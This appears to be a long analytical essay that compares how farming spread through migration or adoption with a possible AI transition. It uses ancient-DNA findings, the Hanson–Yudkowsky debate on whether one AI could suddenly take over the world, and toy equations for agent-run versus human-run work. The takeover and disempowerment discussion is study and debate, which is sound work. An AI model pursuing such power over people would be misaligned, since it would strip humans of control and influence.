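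Vicente and colleagues estimate from ancient DNA that one early herder from Kasteelberg, on South Africa's west coast, had 40% to 54% East African ancestry. That is at least five times the Nama figure, though one person may not represent the early herders as a whole. At Oakhurst rockshelter, near the southern coast, the local population had been genetically continuous for 9,000 years, and herder and farmer ancestry entered the region only in the last 2,000, according to *9,000 years of genetic continuity in southernmost Africa demonstrated at Oakhurst rockshelter*.

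It is harder to tell how many foragers chose to herd. *Complex Ancient Genetic Structure and Cultural Transitions in Southern African Populations* takes the genetic similarity between herders and foragers as a sign that herding may have spread without much migration. *The genomic prehistory of peoples speaking Khoisan languages* emphasises a gene variant for digesting milk that probably came from East Africa and is more common in herding groups than in foraging groups. This supports the view that herding spread through migration, although the Kwepe herders of Angola rarely carry the variant.

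Marriage could produce the same low percentages as learning. Suppose a herder from East Africa has children with a local woman, their sons inherit the herd and also marry local women, and so on. East African ancestry falls to 50% in the first generation, 25% in the second, 12.5% in the third and about 6% in the fourth, which is below the Nama figure, even if every herder learned from a herding father. The male bias makes this explanation more plausible. Such marriages can count as cultural diffusion, but they are a different process from a band of foragers acquiring sheep and teaching the next band.

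The evidence therefore supports a mixed route in southern Africa, in which migrants introduced herding and local people supplied much of the ancestry of later herders. Jerardino's team may be right that local participation was high, but the speed at which herding spread doesn't show it.

### The eastern Baltic

Researchers once cited the eastern Baltic as a case of adoption without migration. *Paleogenomic Evidence for Multi-generational Mixing between Neolithic Farmers and Mesolithic Hunter-Gatherers* (González-Fortes, Jones and colleagues, 2017) summarised the view at the time that the transition there had been gradual, with little or no genetic input from incoming farmers.

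*The genetic prehistory of the Baltic Sea region* (Mittnik, Wang and colleagues, 2018) confirmed the lack of farmer ancestry but gave a different account of how farming arrived. Its 38 genomes from around the Baltic and Russia included those of pottery-making foragers from Lithuania and Estonia, none of whom showed any sign of mixing with Europe's farmers. Archaeologists call the period Neolithic in this region because of its pottery, but foraging remained the main way of life. Farming and herding became important only about 5,000 years ago, when migrants arrived from the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas.

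Baltic foragers adopted pottery at least 2,000 years before the migrants came. They kept hunting and fishing, and pottery didn't lead them into farming. Adding a useful technique in this way is the counterpart of using AI as a tool.

A population that fully adopts farming or herding may still be replaced later. *Subsistence transition preceded population turnover in the eastern Colombian Andes* traces one population in the highlands around Bogotá through a change in diet that most likely reflects the start of maize growing. The people kept the ancestry of the region's foragers through this change, but another population replaced them later, in a separate event.

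### The Ethiopian highlands

In south-west Ethiopia the shift to farming is still under way, so researchers can compare living groups that have responded to it differently. Washington State University's *How the transition to agriculture affects populations in the present day* describes five groups whose DNA geneticists sampled. The Chabu are hunter-gatherers, the Majang grow crops on a small scale, and the Shekkacho, Bench and Sheko farm more intensively.

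In *Hunter-gatherer genomes reveal diverse demographic trajectories during the rise of farming*, Gopalan, Berl and colleagues (2022) used the DNA to estimate how each population's size had changed. The Chabu have declined over the past 1,400 years, while other groups that share their ancient Ethiopian forager ancestry have not. The researchers suggest the difference may come from how foragers responded to farmers moving in: some took up farming, some had children with farmers and some specialised in particular kinds of work.

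In Europe, forager ancestry mostly shrank along with foraging. In Ethiopia, however, people with forager ancestry have kept up their numbers in groups that farm, while those who still forage have become fewer. This doesn't prove that taking up farming prevented a decline, because the groups may also have differed in land, disease or how their neighbours treated them.

### A model of competition and conversion

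These cases differ in how fast the newcomers multiplied, how much they harmed the foragers and how many foragers joined them. Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, put all three into a pair of equations adapted from ecology. With H for the number of foragers and F for the number of farmers, they can be written:

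dH/dt = r₁H(1 − H/K₁) − m₁HF

dF/dt = r₂F(1 − F/K₂) + a·m₁HF − m₂HF

The first term in each equation describes one group's own growth, as in the wave-of-advance model, with carrying capacity K₁ for foragers and K₂ for farmers. The farmers' growth rate, r₂, includes immigration from outside the region. The term m₁HF is the number of foragers lost each year through contact with farmers, and m₂HF is the number of farmers lost each year through contact with foragers. These losses can come from violence, disease, damage to hunting grounds or people leaving the area. The assimilation term, a, is the fraction of the lost foragers who become farmers.

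These equations give a test of whether foragers can survive as foragers. Suppose farmers have filled the land, so that F = K₂, and only a few foragers remain. The foragers' numbers then change at a rate of r₁ − m₁K₂ per head, so they recover if their own growth rate, r₁, is greater than m₁K₂ and disappear if it is smaller.

The farmers' growth rate doesn't appear in this condition. It affects how soon the foragers disappear, but not whether they do. The team's calculations showed the same pattern. With m₁ fixed at 0.01, foragers survived when their own growth was above about 1.5% a year and disappeared when it was below, across the whole range of farmer growth rates tried. The foragers were gone in 400 to 500 years when farmers grew fast and foragers slowly, but it could take about 900 years in less extreme cases.

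Assimilation doesn't appear in the condition either. When foragers take up farming, there are fewer foragers and more farmers, which increases the pressure on those who still forage. In the model, a higher assimilation rate therefore ends foraging sooner, though more of the foragers' descendants survive among the farmers.

The researchers fitted the model to radiocarbon dates from three regions of about 50,000 square kilometres each. They used the number of dates in each period as a rough guide to population. The table gives their average estimates, with 95% ranges in brackets.

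| Region | Years until farmers outnumbered foragers | Years until foragers disappeared | Simulations in which foragers disappeared within the period studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Iberia | 175 (137–213) | 341 (262–424) | about 98% |
| Denmark | 458 (387–527) | 735 (669–795) | 45% |
| Kyushu, Japan | 417 (315–513) | 523 (389–651) | 100% |

The Danish figure of 735 years probably understates how long foragers lasted, because more than half of the simulations ended with foragers still present. In Iberia and Denmark, the farming population grew faster than births alone would normally allow, so more farmers were probably arriving from elsewhere. Kyushu's farming population grew more slowly, but of the three regions it had the highest estimated forager losses from contact and the lowest central estimate of assimilation.

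These fits are weak evidence about adoption. The ranges for most of the growth, loss and assimilation rates are wide and overlap between regions. The team also capped assimilation at 30% of the foragers lost through contact, so the fits could not have shown that most of them became farmers. The team considered only outcomes in which farmers survived in the long run, which excluded failed attempts at farming and permanent returns to foraging. The timings are more secure, since the model's result for Iberia agrees with archaeologists' independent estimate that the change took no more than about 400 years.

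### Conditions that favoured adoption

People seem to adopt a practice more readily when they can add it to what they already do. Baltic foragers made pots and continued to fish. In the twentieth century, some Kalahari foragers kept small flocks of goats while still relying on wild food. People at Girmeler used sickles and plastered their floors centuries before farming villages spread through the region. These cases show that single practices can spread without a large migration.

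The claim that herding is also easier to learn than farming is conjecture. Jerardino and colleagues argued by elimination that herders and farmers have similar birth rates and move similar distances, so the front in southern Africa must have moved faster because herding is easier to learn. That argument depends on the same assumptions about movement and conversion as their speed estimate. The Baltic is a counterexample, since migrants brought herding there even though local foragers had thousands of years in which they might have learned it from someone else.

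Long contact with farmers gives foragers more time to learn farming and marry into farming communities, and there is good evidence that mixing can increase with time. Tsoupas and colleagues found such an increase along the Danube route. González-Fortes and colleagues describe a woman with 61.7% forager ancestry who lived in Romania about 5,400 years ago, long after farming had reached the area. They could not tell whether her forager ancestors had joined a farming village or a few farmers had joined a foraging one.

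But contact alone was not enough to make foragers farm. In southern Scandinavia, the frontier of farming did not move for more than a thousand years, although there is plenty of evidence that farmers and foragers dealt with each other during that time. The foragers had known about farming for dozens of generations when it finally spread north about 6,000 years ago, and it then spread quickly, brought by farmers who moved in.

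A small growth advantage for farmers should favour adoption. Suppose every thousand farmers convert one forager a year. Births then add 30 farmers for every convert if they increase the farming population by 3% a year, but only five if they increase it by 0.5%. Converts therefore make up a larger share of new farmers when growth is slow, and slow growth also prolongs contact between farmers and foragers.

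This is still conjecture for the actual cases. Central Anatolia fits the idea, because people there took up farming before the full combination of crops, herds and pottery existed, and early farming may have given them only a modest advantage, but nobody has measured that advantage. Kyushu is evidence against the idea, because its farming population grew slowly and there was apparently little assimilation, but the estimates are too uncertain to settle the matter.

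Land of little use to farmers clearly helped some foragers persist. Yeni Şafak's *Ancient DNA reveals Anatolian farmers reshaped Europe's genetic makeup* (2026) reports on a study in *Nature* which found that the wetlands of north-western Europe were a rare refuge for foragers. In southern Kyushu, poor soil for irrigated rice probably delayed farming. Such land gave foragers time by keeping farmers out or slowing them down. It also gave foragers less reason to farm, since crops that did well elsewhere did badly there.

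## What past transitions can and cannot show about AI

In most of Europe farmers multiplied and replaced foragers, while in central Anatolia many foragers became farmers themselves. Someone who expects AI agents to leave people with little influence could build an argument on the European case. It would have five steps:

1. Farming often spread by replacement.
2. It did so because farmers multiplied faster than foragers and few foragers converted.
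3. AI agents can multiply faster than human-run activity.
4. Few humans can cross over to the agents' side.
5. So humans would be left with little influence.

People often compare AI with the start of farming, usually to ask whether life got better or worse. The Irish Examiner's *Could AI be as transformative as the emergence of agriculture?* mentions that early farmers were often shorter, sicker and more overworked than foragers. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* says the harm lasted about ten thousand years for farming and about a century for industry. Those harms fell on farmers and factory workers, who were part of the new way of life, whereas the five-step argument concerns people left out of it. Nobody seems to have published work applying the ancient-DNA findings to AI.

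### The premises about farming

Premise 1 holds for Europe, but it is not a general rule. The archaeologist Peter Bellwood has argued that it comes close to one. Khan, in *The day of the farmer*, summarises his thesis that the first groups to farm grew rapidly and largely replaced their neighbours, so the populations that dominate the world today descend from a very small set of cultures. Central Anatolia and south-west Ethiopia don't fit this thesis. *How the transition to agriculture affects populations in the present day* reports that farmers and herders began arriving in south-west Ethiopia 1,500 to 2,000 years ago and that foragers still live beside them. Geneticists also have far more ancient genomes from Europe than from most regions, so counting well-studied cases probably overstates how common replacement was.

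Even the European expansion began with adoption. LaPolice and colleagues note that the farming that spread into Europe came from Anatolia, where local foragers had taken it up. A single transition can therefore follow both models in turn. With AI, a few firms might hand their bookkeeping to agents, and copies of those agents might then win clients from firms elsewhere that had not given agents any work.

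Premise 2 has good support in Europe. The number of farmers could grow by about 3% a year on new land, while only about one farmer in a thousand converted a forager. LaPolice's estimate of the cultural effect, 0.5%, is also close to the 0.7% to 2.3% from earlier work on mitochondrial DNA. That earlier evidence was weaker, because Isern and colleagues studied a single maternal lineage, claimed a confidence level of only 80% or more, and could not detect regional differences.

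The word "because" in premise 2 is harder to justify. In the competition model of Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues, foragers disappear because contact with farmers harms them, for example when fields replace hunting grounds, not because farmers multiply faster. So the argument also needs the premise that newcomers take something the existing population depends on. Otherwise, faster growth would make foragers a small share of the population but leave them hunting as before.

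The same gap between relative and absolute loss exists for AI. Suppose the new accounting firm with copied agents serves only businesses that never had a bookkeeper. The old office then does a shrinking share of bookkeeping but keeps its 400 clients. If this happened across the whole economy, people would be disempowered only in relative terms. Absolute disempowerment would require agents to take customers, land or energy from people.

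### What the premises about AI would need

Showing that agents can be copied quickly would not establish premise 3. Just as births and land limited the growth of farming families, chips, electricity and paying customers limit the growth of agent-run activity. Testing the premise requires comparing the growth of all agent-run activity under those limits with the growth of all human-run activity. Human-run activity includes the work of people who use AI as a tool, which may also speed up.

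Premise 4 is ambiguous because "crossing over" can mean two things. It could mean becoming a member of the expanding group, as a forager could by taking up farming. No person can become an AI agent, so in this sense the premise is true of everyone and the farming evidence adds nothing to it. Crossing over could also mean that an existing organisation delegates work to agents. In that sense the premise may well be false, because any organisation that can afford an agent can try. To test this second reading, researchers would have to measure how much agent-run activity began as work delegated by existing organisations, and what those organisations can still decide.

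Europe's low learning rate shows that few foragers took up farming, but it doesn't show that few could have. Foragers who became farmers also decided when to sow and what to slaughter, whereas owners who delegate to AI agents give up operating decisions. Human influence could therefore fall even if many owners make the switch. If few do, people could still keep a good deal of influence, provided they own the new firms or can regulate them.

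### Hanson's growth eras

The economist Robin Hanson tried to forecast an AI transition from much longer trends. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he divided human history into eras of steady growth, each much faster than the one before.

| Era | Time for population or output to double | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | 7 |
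| Industry | about 15 years | 10 by 2008 |

Farming sped up economic growth about 250-fold, and industry sped it up about another 60-fold. Hanson suggested another jump of that size would make the world economy double every one to four weeks. Dividing a 15-year doubling time by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months, so his range is somewhat too fast on his own figures. He thought only a replacement for human labour could cause such a jump, since wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, and he expected that replacement to be machine workers that could be copied cheaply.

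This forecast is based on two jumps, and its measure changes from the number of people to the value of what they produce. Hanson warned against being confident that the pattern would continue, though he thought it would be foolish to ignore it. The totals also can't show whether one group replaced another, because they would look the same whether foragers had learned to farm or farmers had displaced them.

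Hanson's *History of Transition Inequality*, a June 2008 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, compares how far the pioneers of each era displaced everyone else. When successive waves of early humans left Africa, later waves seem to have displaced earlier ones almost completely. Hanson estimated that invading farmers contributed 20% to 50% of the later population in Europe, Africa and Bali, and concluded that locals had learned the new techniques fast enough to survive. The pioneers' advantage was smaller still with industry. Western Europe had about 18% of the world's people in 1500, and Hanson thought it unlikely that more than half of people today descend from them. Even half would be less than a threefold gain in population share.

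The next day, in *Outside View of Singularity*, he offered three reasons for the decline. First, when people can share information, a new technique can spread without its inventors displacing anyone. Second, societies that depend on each other are harder to displace, which may be why Britain gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe despite starting industrialisation. Third, faster growth gives pioneers fewer generations in which to outbreed others, if their lead lasts a fixed fraction of a doubling time. With 25-year generations, one doubling took about 10,000 generations among foragers, 36 among farmers and less than one in the industrial era.

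The point about generations works in the opposite direction for AI. If an agent could be copied in an hour and the economy doubled in a month, each doubling would allow about 700 rounds of copying, far more than the number of generations farmers had per doubling. Hanson acknowledged that this reason was sensitive to generation times and relied more on the other two. He expected only moderate inequality from the next transition.

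### Whether knowledge of farming leaked

That November Hanson debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky over whether a single AI could suddenly become powerful enough to take over the world. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. In one of his posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the winner of a technological race pulls ahead. For example, competitors may all survive if each has its own niche, and rivals can copy the leader if information leaks. He wrote that the first form of life seems to have eliminated every other, but that farming and industry led to much less inequality between competitors, mainly because information had become "much leakier". He took this as a good sign for the future.

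Ancient DNA from Europe contradicts the figures behind this claim. Hanson's 20% to 50% was reasonable in 2008, because it was close to several estimates geneticists had made from the DNA of living people. Studies of ancient genomes have since estimated farmer ancestry at above 75% across Neolithic Europe. LaPolice and colleagues report that even after later migrations and mixing, only 10% to 15% of the ancestry of today's Europeans comes from the hunter-gatherers.

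Foragers may have known about farming but had other reasons for not taking it up. In southern Scandinavia, they had known about it for more than a thousand years before it spread there. Penn State's account of LaPolice's study describes hunter-gatherers who largely went on foraging while farming displaced their way of life. If they knew about farming and were still displaced, Hanson's argument has a more serious problem than a wrong percentage, because leaks protect people only if they can use what they learn. To use knowledge of farming, a forager needed seed, animals, suitable land and a reason to change.

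A weaker version of Hanson's pattern still holds. European foragers left more of a trace than, on his account, the early waves out of Africa did, and industry displaced far fewer people than farming did. In most villages studied in western Anatolia, newcomers contributed about half to three-quarters of the ancestry, which is closer to his range. But the big drop in displacement now comes between farming and industry, and a single drop is weak evidence for a trend.

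Hanson was also comparing competitors, such as rival societies or AI projects, not people with AI agents. A reader of his June post objected that AI would leak less than farming, since its owner can keep the code on a server. But the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, cites the Chinese open models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as signs that rivals with less money and fewer advanced chips can catch up quickly. Such leaks make it harder for one company to dominate. Their effect on an accounting office is less clear, because cheap agents from many suppliers would make it easier both for the office to delegate and for someone to open a competing firm staffed by copies of AI agents.

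### Trends, causes and hammers

Yudkowsky objected to extending trends across a change in their causes. He accepted that past statistics are the best guide when new cases resemble old ones, as when estimating how long a project will take. His counterexample was Moore's law, the tendency for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Human engineers produced that trend while thinking at human speed. If minds running a million times as fast took over the engineering, he argued, there would be no reason to expect the old rate to continue. He preferred to reason from the causes, even if that gave only loose conclusions such as "things should speed up here".

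Hanson did not treat his series as a law, and put the probability that it would break at between a quarter and a half. But he rejected the choice between surface trends and deep causes. He replied that any two things are alike in some respects and not in others, and that the purpose of the comparison decides which respects matter. A hammer's weight and volume matter for carrying it, for example, but its colour and texture matter for hanging it on a wall as decoration. He argued that economists had tested their concepts of innovation and growth on many different cases, and that by those concepts farming and industry were relevantly similar to the creation of machine minds.

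Yudkowsky answered that choosing the relevant features still takes causal reasoning. We know that weight matters for carrying a hammer because we can picture carrying it, and picturing this also shows that shape matters, which Hanson had left out. Yudkowsky thought that putting farming, industry and self-improving AI in the same category assumed most of the conclusion.

Yudkowsky's objection is convincing as far as the numbers are concerned. Farmers' 3% growth came from human births, and the conversion rate of one in a thousand came from how two particular kinds of community lived beside each other. Neither these figures nor Hanson's doubling times can tell us how fast companies will buy chips or how many offices will delegate their bookkeeping.

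Hanson's reply is stronger for relationships between quantities. If a new way of life grows both by multiplying and by gaining converts, the relative size of those two flows determines how much of it descends from the old population. This is true of both farms and accounting firms, whatever drives each flow. Researchers can therefore use the farming precedent to choose which quantities to measure in an AI transition, but they have to get the numbers from data on AI.

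Reasoning from causes can also lead to wrong predictions. Hanson expected scanned and copied human brains to come before other forms of advanced AI, and by Hanson's account, Yudkowsky expected programmers to write advanced AI by hand. The agents now in use came instead from companies training neural networks on large amounts of data.

### Industrialisation and colonial conquest

Farming is only one of the available precedents. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* concedes that there are very few cases to compare, and that AI might be more like the arrival of a new, smarter species than like a technology. Even among human precedents, the choice of precedent greatly affects what one would expect from AI.

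Industrialisation is the most reassuring transition on premise 4, because so many people moved from farming to industry. In figures Carvalho cites for Britain, agriculture's share of men's employment fell from 61.2% to 28.6% between 1700 and 1840, while industry's share rose from 18.5% to 47.3%. Other countries copied the machines and factories, but a country could industrialise while some of its people lost their position. Carvalho mentions Japan's samurai, whose skill with the sword mattered little once the state could give conscripted peasants modern rifles. Likewise, an accounting firm could adopt AI agents successfully and no longer need its accountants.

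Carvalho doubts that AI will repeat the industrial pattern. Industrial machines took over physical tasks, and displaced workers could move to tasks that needed more thought. AI takes over the thinking, so the workers it displaces may have no more demanding tasks to move to. It is also useful in far more kinds of work than a power loom, and a few companies can supply it to the whole world. Carvalho adds that industrialisation turned out well partly because governments extended the vote and built welfare states. Elites made those concessions when they needed workers, and they might not need workers in future.

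Carvalho considers colonialism's effect on Indigenous societies the closest precedent for a damaging AI transition. Colonial governments took land and children and suppressed rituals, hunting, fishing and political institutions. Many communities lost the ability to keep up practices that had lasted thousands of years, and their members found it hard to join the new economy. In Carvalho's scenario, people become less capable as AI spreads, whereas foragers in the farming models can be outnumbered or crowded out but stay just as good at foraging.

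He describes how this could happen without conquest. DeepMind's coding system AlphaCode performed at the level of the median participant in programming contests, and its successor beat 85% of them. A student who reads about these results may decide not to learn to code. If many do the same, the next group of programmers is weaker, firms have more reason to use AI, and even fewer students learn. Younger people then have fewer skilled colleagues and neighbours to learn from, which lowers skills further.

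This mechanism is possible, but no one has observed it, and Carvalho presents the scenario as an unlikely extreme. Some of his evidence goes against it. After AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, human players studied its moves and changed how they played, and in 2023 one player beat a top program by exploiting its weaknesses. He also cites studies in which AI made customer-support staff and programmers more productive.

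The colonial comparison is also open to Yudkowsky's objection. Colonial governments set out to break up the societies they ruled, whereas Carvalho's students respond to their job prospects. The outcomes might be similar, but the causes are different, so the history can show that such a collapse is possible but not that AI is likely to cause one. The comparison does correct a weakness in Hanson's way of counting. Western Europeans left few descendants in many of the countries they ruled, so counting descendants would miss most of their power there.

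The table shows how much the expected outcome depends on the precedent.

| Precedent | Did the people already there take up the new way of life? | What it would suggest for an existing accounting office |
|---|---|---|
| Farming in most of Europe | Very few did | New firms with copied agents take most of the work, whatever the office decides |
| Farming in central Anatolia | Most of the first farmers were local | The office delegates and stays in business |
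| Industrialisation | Many workers and countries did | The office changes, and its staff move to other work |
| Colonial conquest | Rulers dispossessed them, and many found it hard to join the new economy | Whoever controls the agents sets the terms, and the staff's skills decay |

The precedent also affects which remedies look useful. Carvalho thinks the danger comes from the people who would own and direct AI, so he proposes ways to limit their power. He wants competition authorities to consider how much of the economy one person or organisation controls, as well as prices and market shares. In his example, an investor buys 51% of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51% of ten others worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51% of ten more worth $1 billion each. The investor then controls $300 billion of business but is entitled to only about 30% of its profits. A regulator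 that examined one industry at a time could miss this.

Carvalho also proposes filling some legislative seats and minor offices by lot, as ancient Athens did for councils and juries. Randomly chosen citizens would have less expertise, but he thinks AI will make expertise less scarce in government, and that protecting ordinary people's interests from a small elite will be harder. Finally, he wants democratic countries outside the United States to build AI systems they own and control. Otherwise they could depend on American companies for much of their mental work and on the United States for their defence, and could also lose much of their tax base. He describes these measures as neither complete nor definitive.

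They would help less if AI agents displaced people the way farmers displaced foragers in Europe. No single group of farmers needed to dominate for foragers to lose their land, and a thousand small firms with copied agents could take the old offices' clients as thoroughly as one large firm could. Strong competition policy might even speed this up by making agents cheaper and new firms easier to start. Choosing legislators by lot would still be useful, because it would keep some public decisions with ordinary people even if agents ran most of the economy.

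## A simple model of human-run and agent-run activity

The farming precedent can't provide growth rates for AI, but a few equations can show how growth and delegation combine. The model is an illustration, not a forecast. Its rates are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, not measurements of growth in agent capacity.

Imagine a region that gets through 100 units of accounting work a year. People run 99 of them and AI agents run 1. Let H be human-run activity and A agent-run activity. H grows at rate h as offices gain clients and new human-run offices open, and A grows at rate a as firms start more copies of their agents. Offices also delegate work to agents, at cHA/(H + A) units a year:

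dH/dt = hH − cHA/(H + A)

dA/dt = aA + cHA/(H + A)

The rates are continuous, so a rate of 0.03 means growth of about 3% a year, and a rate of 1 multiplies an activity by about 2.7 in a year.

The delegation term depends on both groups, because owners need work to hand over and agents to hand it to. While agents are rare, the term is close to cA, so each unit of agent-run activity draws in c more units a year. Once agents do nearly everything, it is close to cH, so the remaining human-run offices hand over a fraction c of their work each year. Isern and colleagues used a term of the same form for marriages between foragers and farmers: the product of the two populations divided by their total. If some offices also take work back in the same way, c is the net rate.

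### The agents' share over time

Let x = A/(H + A) be the agents' share of all activity. Per unit, agent-run activity grows at a + c(1 − x) and human-run activity at h − cx. The ratio A/H grows at the difference between these two rates, which is a − h + c, because the terms in x cancel. Rewritten for the share, this gives

dx/dt = (a − h + c)x(1 − x)

The share follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Its shape depends only on the sum a − h + c. For the share to go from 1% to 50%, the ratio A/H has to rise from 1/99 to 1, which takes ln 99 (about 4.6) divided by the sum. If the sum is 1 per year, this takes about 4.6 years, whatever the individual values of a, h and c.

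| Route | a | h | c | Years for agents to go from 1% to 50% | Human-run work at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion only | 1.03 | 0.03 | 0 | 4.6 | 114 units |
| Half of each | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 4.6 | 81 units |
| Delegation only | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1 | 4.6 | 57 units |

An observer therefore can't identify the route from the agents' share alone. The amount of human-run work differs between the routes, and if the rates were constant, they could calculate c from the share and the totals. But in practice growth rates change, and human-run work can also fall without any delegation once people and agents compete for the same resources.

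Fort had the same difficulty with the speed of farming's spread, because slower population growth can offset more learning.

Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, found that the same curve fitted a wide variety of cases in which a new product replaced an old one. Peterka (1977), in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, lists 17 of their cases with the takeover time, the number of years the new product took to go from 10% to 90% of the market. The takeover time was 58 years for synthetic rubber replacing natural rubber and 10.5 years for oxygen furnaces replacing open-hearth steelmaking. In the model, the takeover time is ln 81, or about 4.4, divided by the sum, so these cases correspond to sums of about 0.08 and 0.42 a year. With the sum of 1 used here, replacement is more than twice as fast as it was in steelmaking.

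Peterka derived such a curve by assuming that each technology's earnings pay for its new plants, so the curve can arise from expansion, without people copying existing users. A technology's growth rate is then its profit per unit of output divided by the investment needed for one more unit of capacity. If both technologies need the same investment, the price cancels when one growth rate is subtracted from the other, leaving the difference in operating costs divided by that investment. Suppose an agent-run firm can serve a client for $500 a year less than a human-run office, and either must invest $2,000 to take on another client. Then a − h is 500/2,000, or 0.25 a year, and the takeover time is about 18 years.

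Spinrad (1979), in *A Generalized Model for Market Substitution*, objected that Peterka's equation makes every technology, even an uneconomic one, grow exponentially as long as the price exceeds its operating cost. Spinrad also thought that an industry financing all its own growth was typical of a planned economy, since in a market economy capital flows in and out. A firm staffed by copied AI agents, for example, might grow for years on investors' money. But the equations Spinrad proposed for market economies had the same mathematical form as Peterka's, with different parameters, so the curve doesn't show who paid for the growth either.

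### Where the agent-run work came from

To trace the route, we have to divide agent-run activity by its origin. One part descends from the original agents, and the other was delegated to agents or grew from delegated work. Aoki, Shida and Shigesada (1996) similarly separated original farmers from converted ones in a model that *The long-time behavior of solutions of a three-component reaction-diffusion model* (2024) analyses further.

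Let q be the share of agent-run activity that descends from the original agents. At the start q is 1. The original agents' part grows at a, while agent-run activity as a whole grows at a + c(1 − x), so q falls:

dq/dt = −c(1 − x)q

Dividing this by the equation for x removes time, and solving what is left gives

q = (x₀/x)^(c/(a − h + c))

where x₀ is the agents' share at the start. As agents approach 100% of all activity, q approaches x₀ raised to the power c/(a − h + c). With x₀ = 1%, the result depends only on how much of the sum delegation supplies.

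| Delegation's part of the sum a − h + c | Final share descended from the original agents |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 95.5% |
| 10% | 63% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 100% | 1% |

If delegation supplies a tenth of the sum, 37% of the final activity has a human lineage, and the share rises to 90% if delegation supplies half. A little delegation therefore has a large effect on lineage, as a little learning did on forager ancestry, but it hardly changes how fast agents take over.

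Delegation has this effect because offices handed over to agents early go on to multiply like the other agent-run ones. In the 10% case, the original agents' share has already dropped to 68% by the time agents do half the work, close to its final 63%. Anything that discourages delegation while agents are still rare should therefore have a large effect on the final lineage. For example, owners might pay more attention to other human-run offices than to the few agent-run firms. LaPolice and colleagues included a similar bias in their equations for foragers, who could be more or less inclined to follow other foragers than farmers. The final farmer ancestry depended almost entirely on the ratio of the learning rate to this bias.

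Geneticists have derived the same formula for a different problem. When a helpful gene variant spreads through a population, genes near it on the same chromosome spread with it, unless the reshuffling of chromosomes between generations separates them. *An approximate sampling formula under genetic hitchhiking* (Etheridge, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger, 2006) traces a neighbouring gene backwards in time. At each moment, the chance that the gene came from a chromosome without the helpful variant is proportional to the share of such chromosomes, just as the chance that agent-run work was newly delegated is proportional to 1 − x. When selection is strong, the fraction of neighbouring genes that stayed with the helpful variant throughout is approximately a small starting share (corresponding to x₀) raised to the power of the reshuffling rate (c) divided by the selective advantage (the sum).

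*Harmonizing hybridization dissonance in conservation* also gives an ecological example. It describes simulations by Currat and others in which an invading species picked up many genes from a local species by interbreeding as it spread. Such genes can remain common in the invader after the local species is extinct.

The lineage percentages depend on two choices that have nothing to do with how people or agents behave. One is the starting date. If we begin counting when agents have 0.01% of activity instead of 1%, and delegation again supplies a tenth of the sum, the original agents' final share is 40% instead of 63%. We can't derive the right date from the equations, because they don't explain where the first agents came from. If A starts at zero, it stays there. Peterka's model had the same limitation, so a new technology had to be added from outside.

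The other choice is how to count growth after a handover. The table uses the geneticist's rule, under which everything that grows from delegated work keeps a human lineage. The stricter rule applied earlier to Skyfall's businesses counts only the work handed over as delegated and counts later growth as copies.

The two rules give very different results in the 10% case. With h = 0.03, a = 0.93 and c = 0.1, agents have 99% of activity after 9.2 years and do about 8,200 units of work. Under the geneticist's rule, about 3,000 of these units have a human lineage, but offices have handed over only about 44 units in total. Under the stricter rule, about 0.5% of agent-run work has a delegated lineage, compared with more than 80% at the same point in the case with delegation only. The stricter rule is therefore better for measuring how much work people gave up, while the geneticist's rule is better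 for comparing AI with farming.

### When people and agents share resources

Human-run activity can grow even as its share of the total falls. In the case with expansion only, agents go from 1% to 99% of the total in 9.2 years, while human-run work grows from 99 to 130 units. The old offices do more work than before, but it is a tiny part of the region's accounting. If human influence followed the share of activity, this would be relative disempowerment.

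That can continue only while there are enough clients, electricity, office space and other resources for both. To include a limit, let K be the total activity these resources can support. Each kind of activity has a renewal rate, b_H or b_A, at which it would replace itself and grow if all resources were free. Competition for resources scales this rate down by the free share. Both kinds also lose a fraction d each year as clients leave, contracts end and equipment wears out. Without delegation, the equations are

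dH/dt = b_H·H(1 − (H + A)/K) − dH

dA/dt = b_A·A(1 − (H + A)/K) − dA

With b_H = 0.13, b_A = 1.13 and d = 0.1, human-run activity grows at 0.03 a year and agent-run activity at 1.03 when almost all resources are free, as before. Human-run activity stops growing when the free share falls to d/b_H, or 77%, because renewal then only balances losses. Agent-run activity can keep growing until the free share falls to d/b_A, or about 9%. Between those two levels, agents can expand while human-run offices lose clients faster than they replace them.

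Once agents fill the limit, the free share stays at about d/b_A. Putting this into the first equation gives the rate at which human-run activity shrinks:

d(1 − b_H/b_A)

With these numbers, human-run activity shrinks at a rate of 0.1 × (1 − 0.13/1.13), or about 0.088 a year, so it halves about every 7.8 years. This happens even though no office has delegated anything and no agent has attacked an office. The offices lose clients at the same rate as before but can no longer replace most of them.

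Doubling the agents' renewal rate would speed up this decline only slightly, with human-run activity halving every 7.4 years instead of every 7.8. However fast agents multiply, the decline can't be faster than d, which corresponds to halving every 6.9 years. The decline would be much slower if the agents' renewal rate were close to that of human-run activity. If b_A were 0.15, human-run activity would take 52 years to halve.

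In the competition model of Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues, the farmers' growth rate didn't affect whether foragers survived, because each group had its own carrying capacity. In this model, human-run and agent-run activity share one limit, and whichever can keep going with fewer free resources eventually displaces the other.

The Aoki model also sets a separate limit on the number of foragers. *On a three-component degenerate reaction-diffusion model for the population of farmers* (2018) finds that all the foragers become farmers if the conversion rate is high, and that the two groups coexist if it is low enough. When farmers have filled their own land and only a few foragers remain, the number of foragers rises if they multiply faster than they convert. If foragers multiply at 3% a year and convert at 1% a year, their number settles at two-thirds of what their own resources could support.

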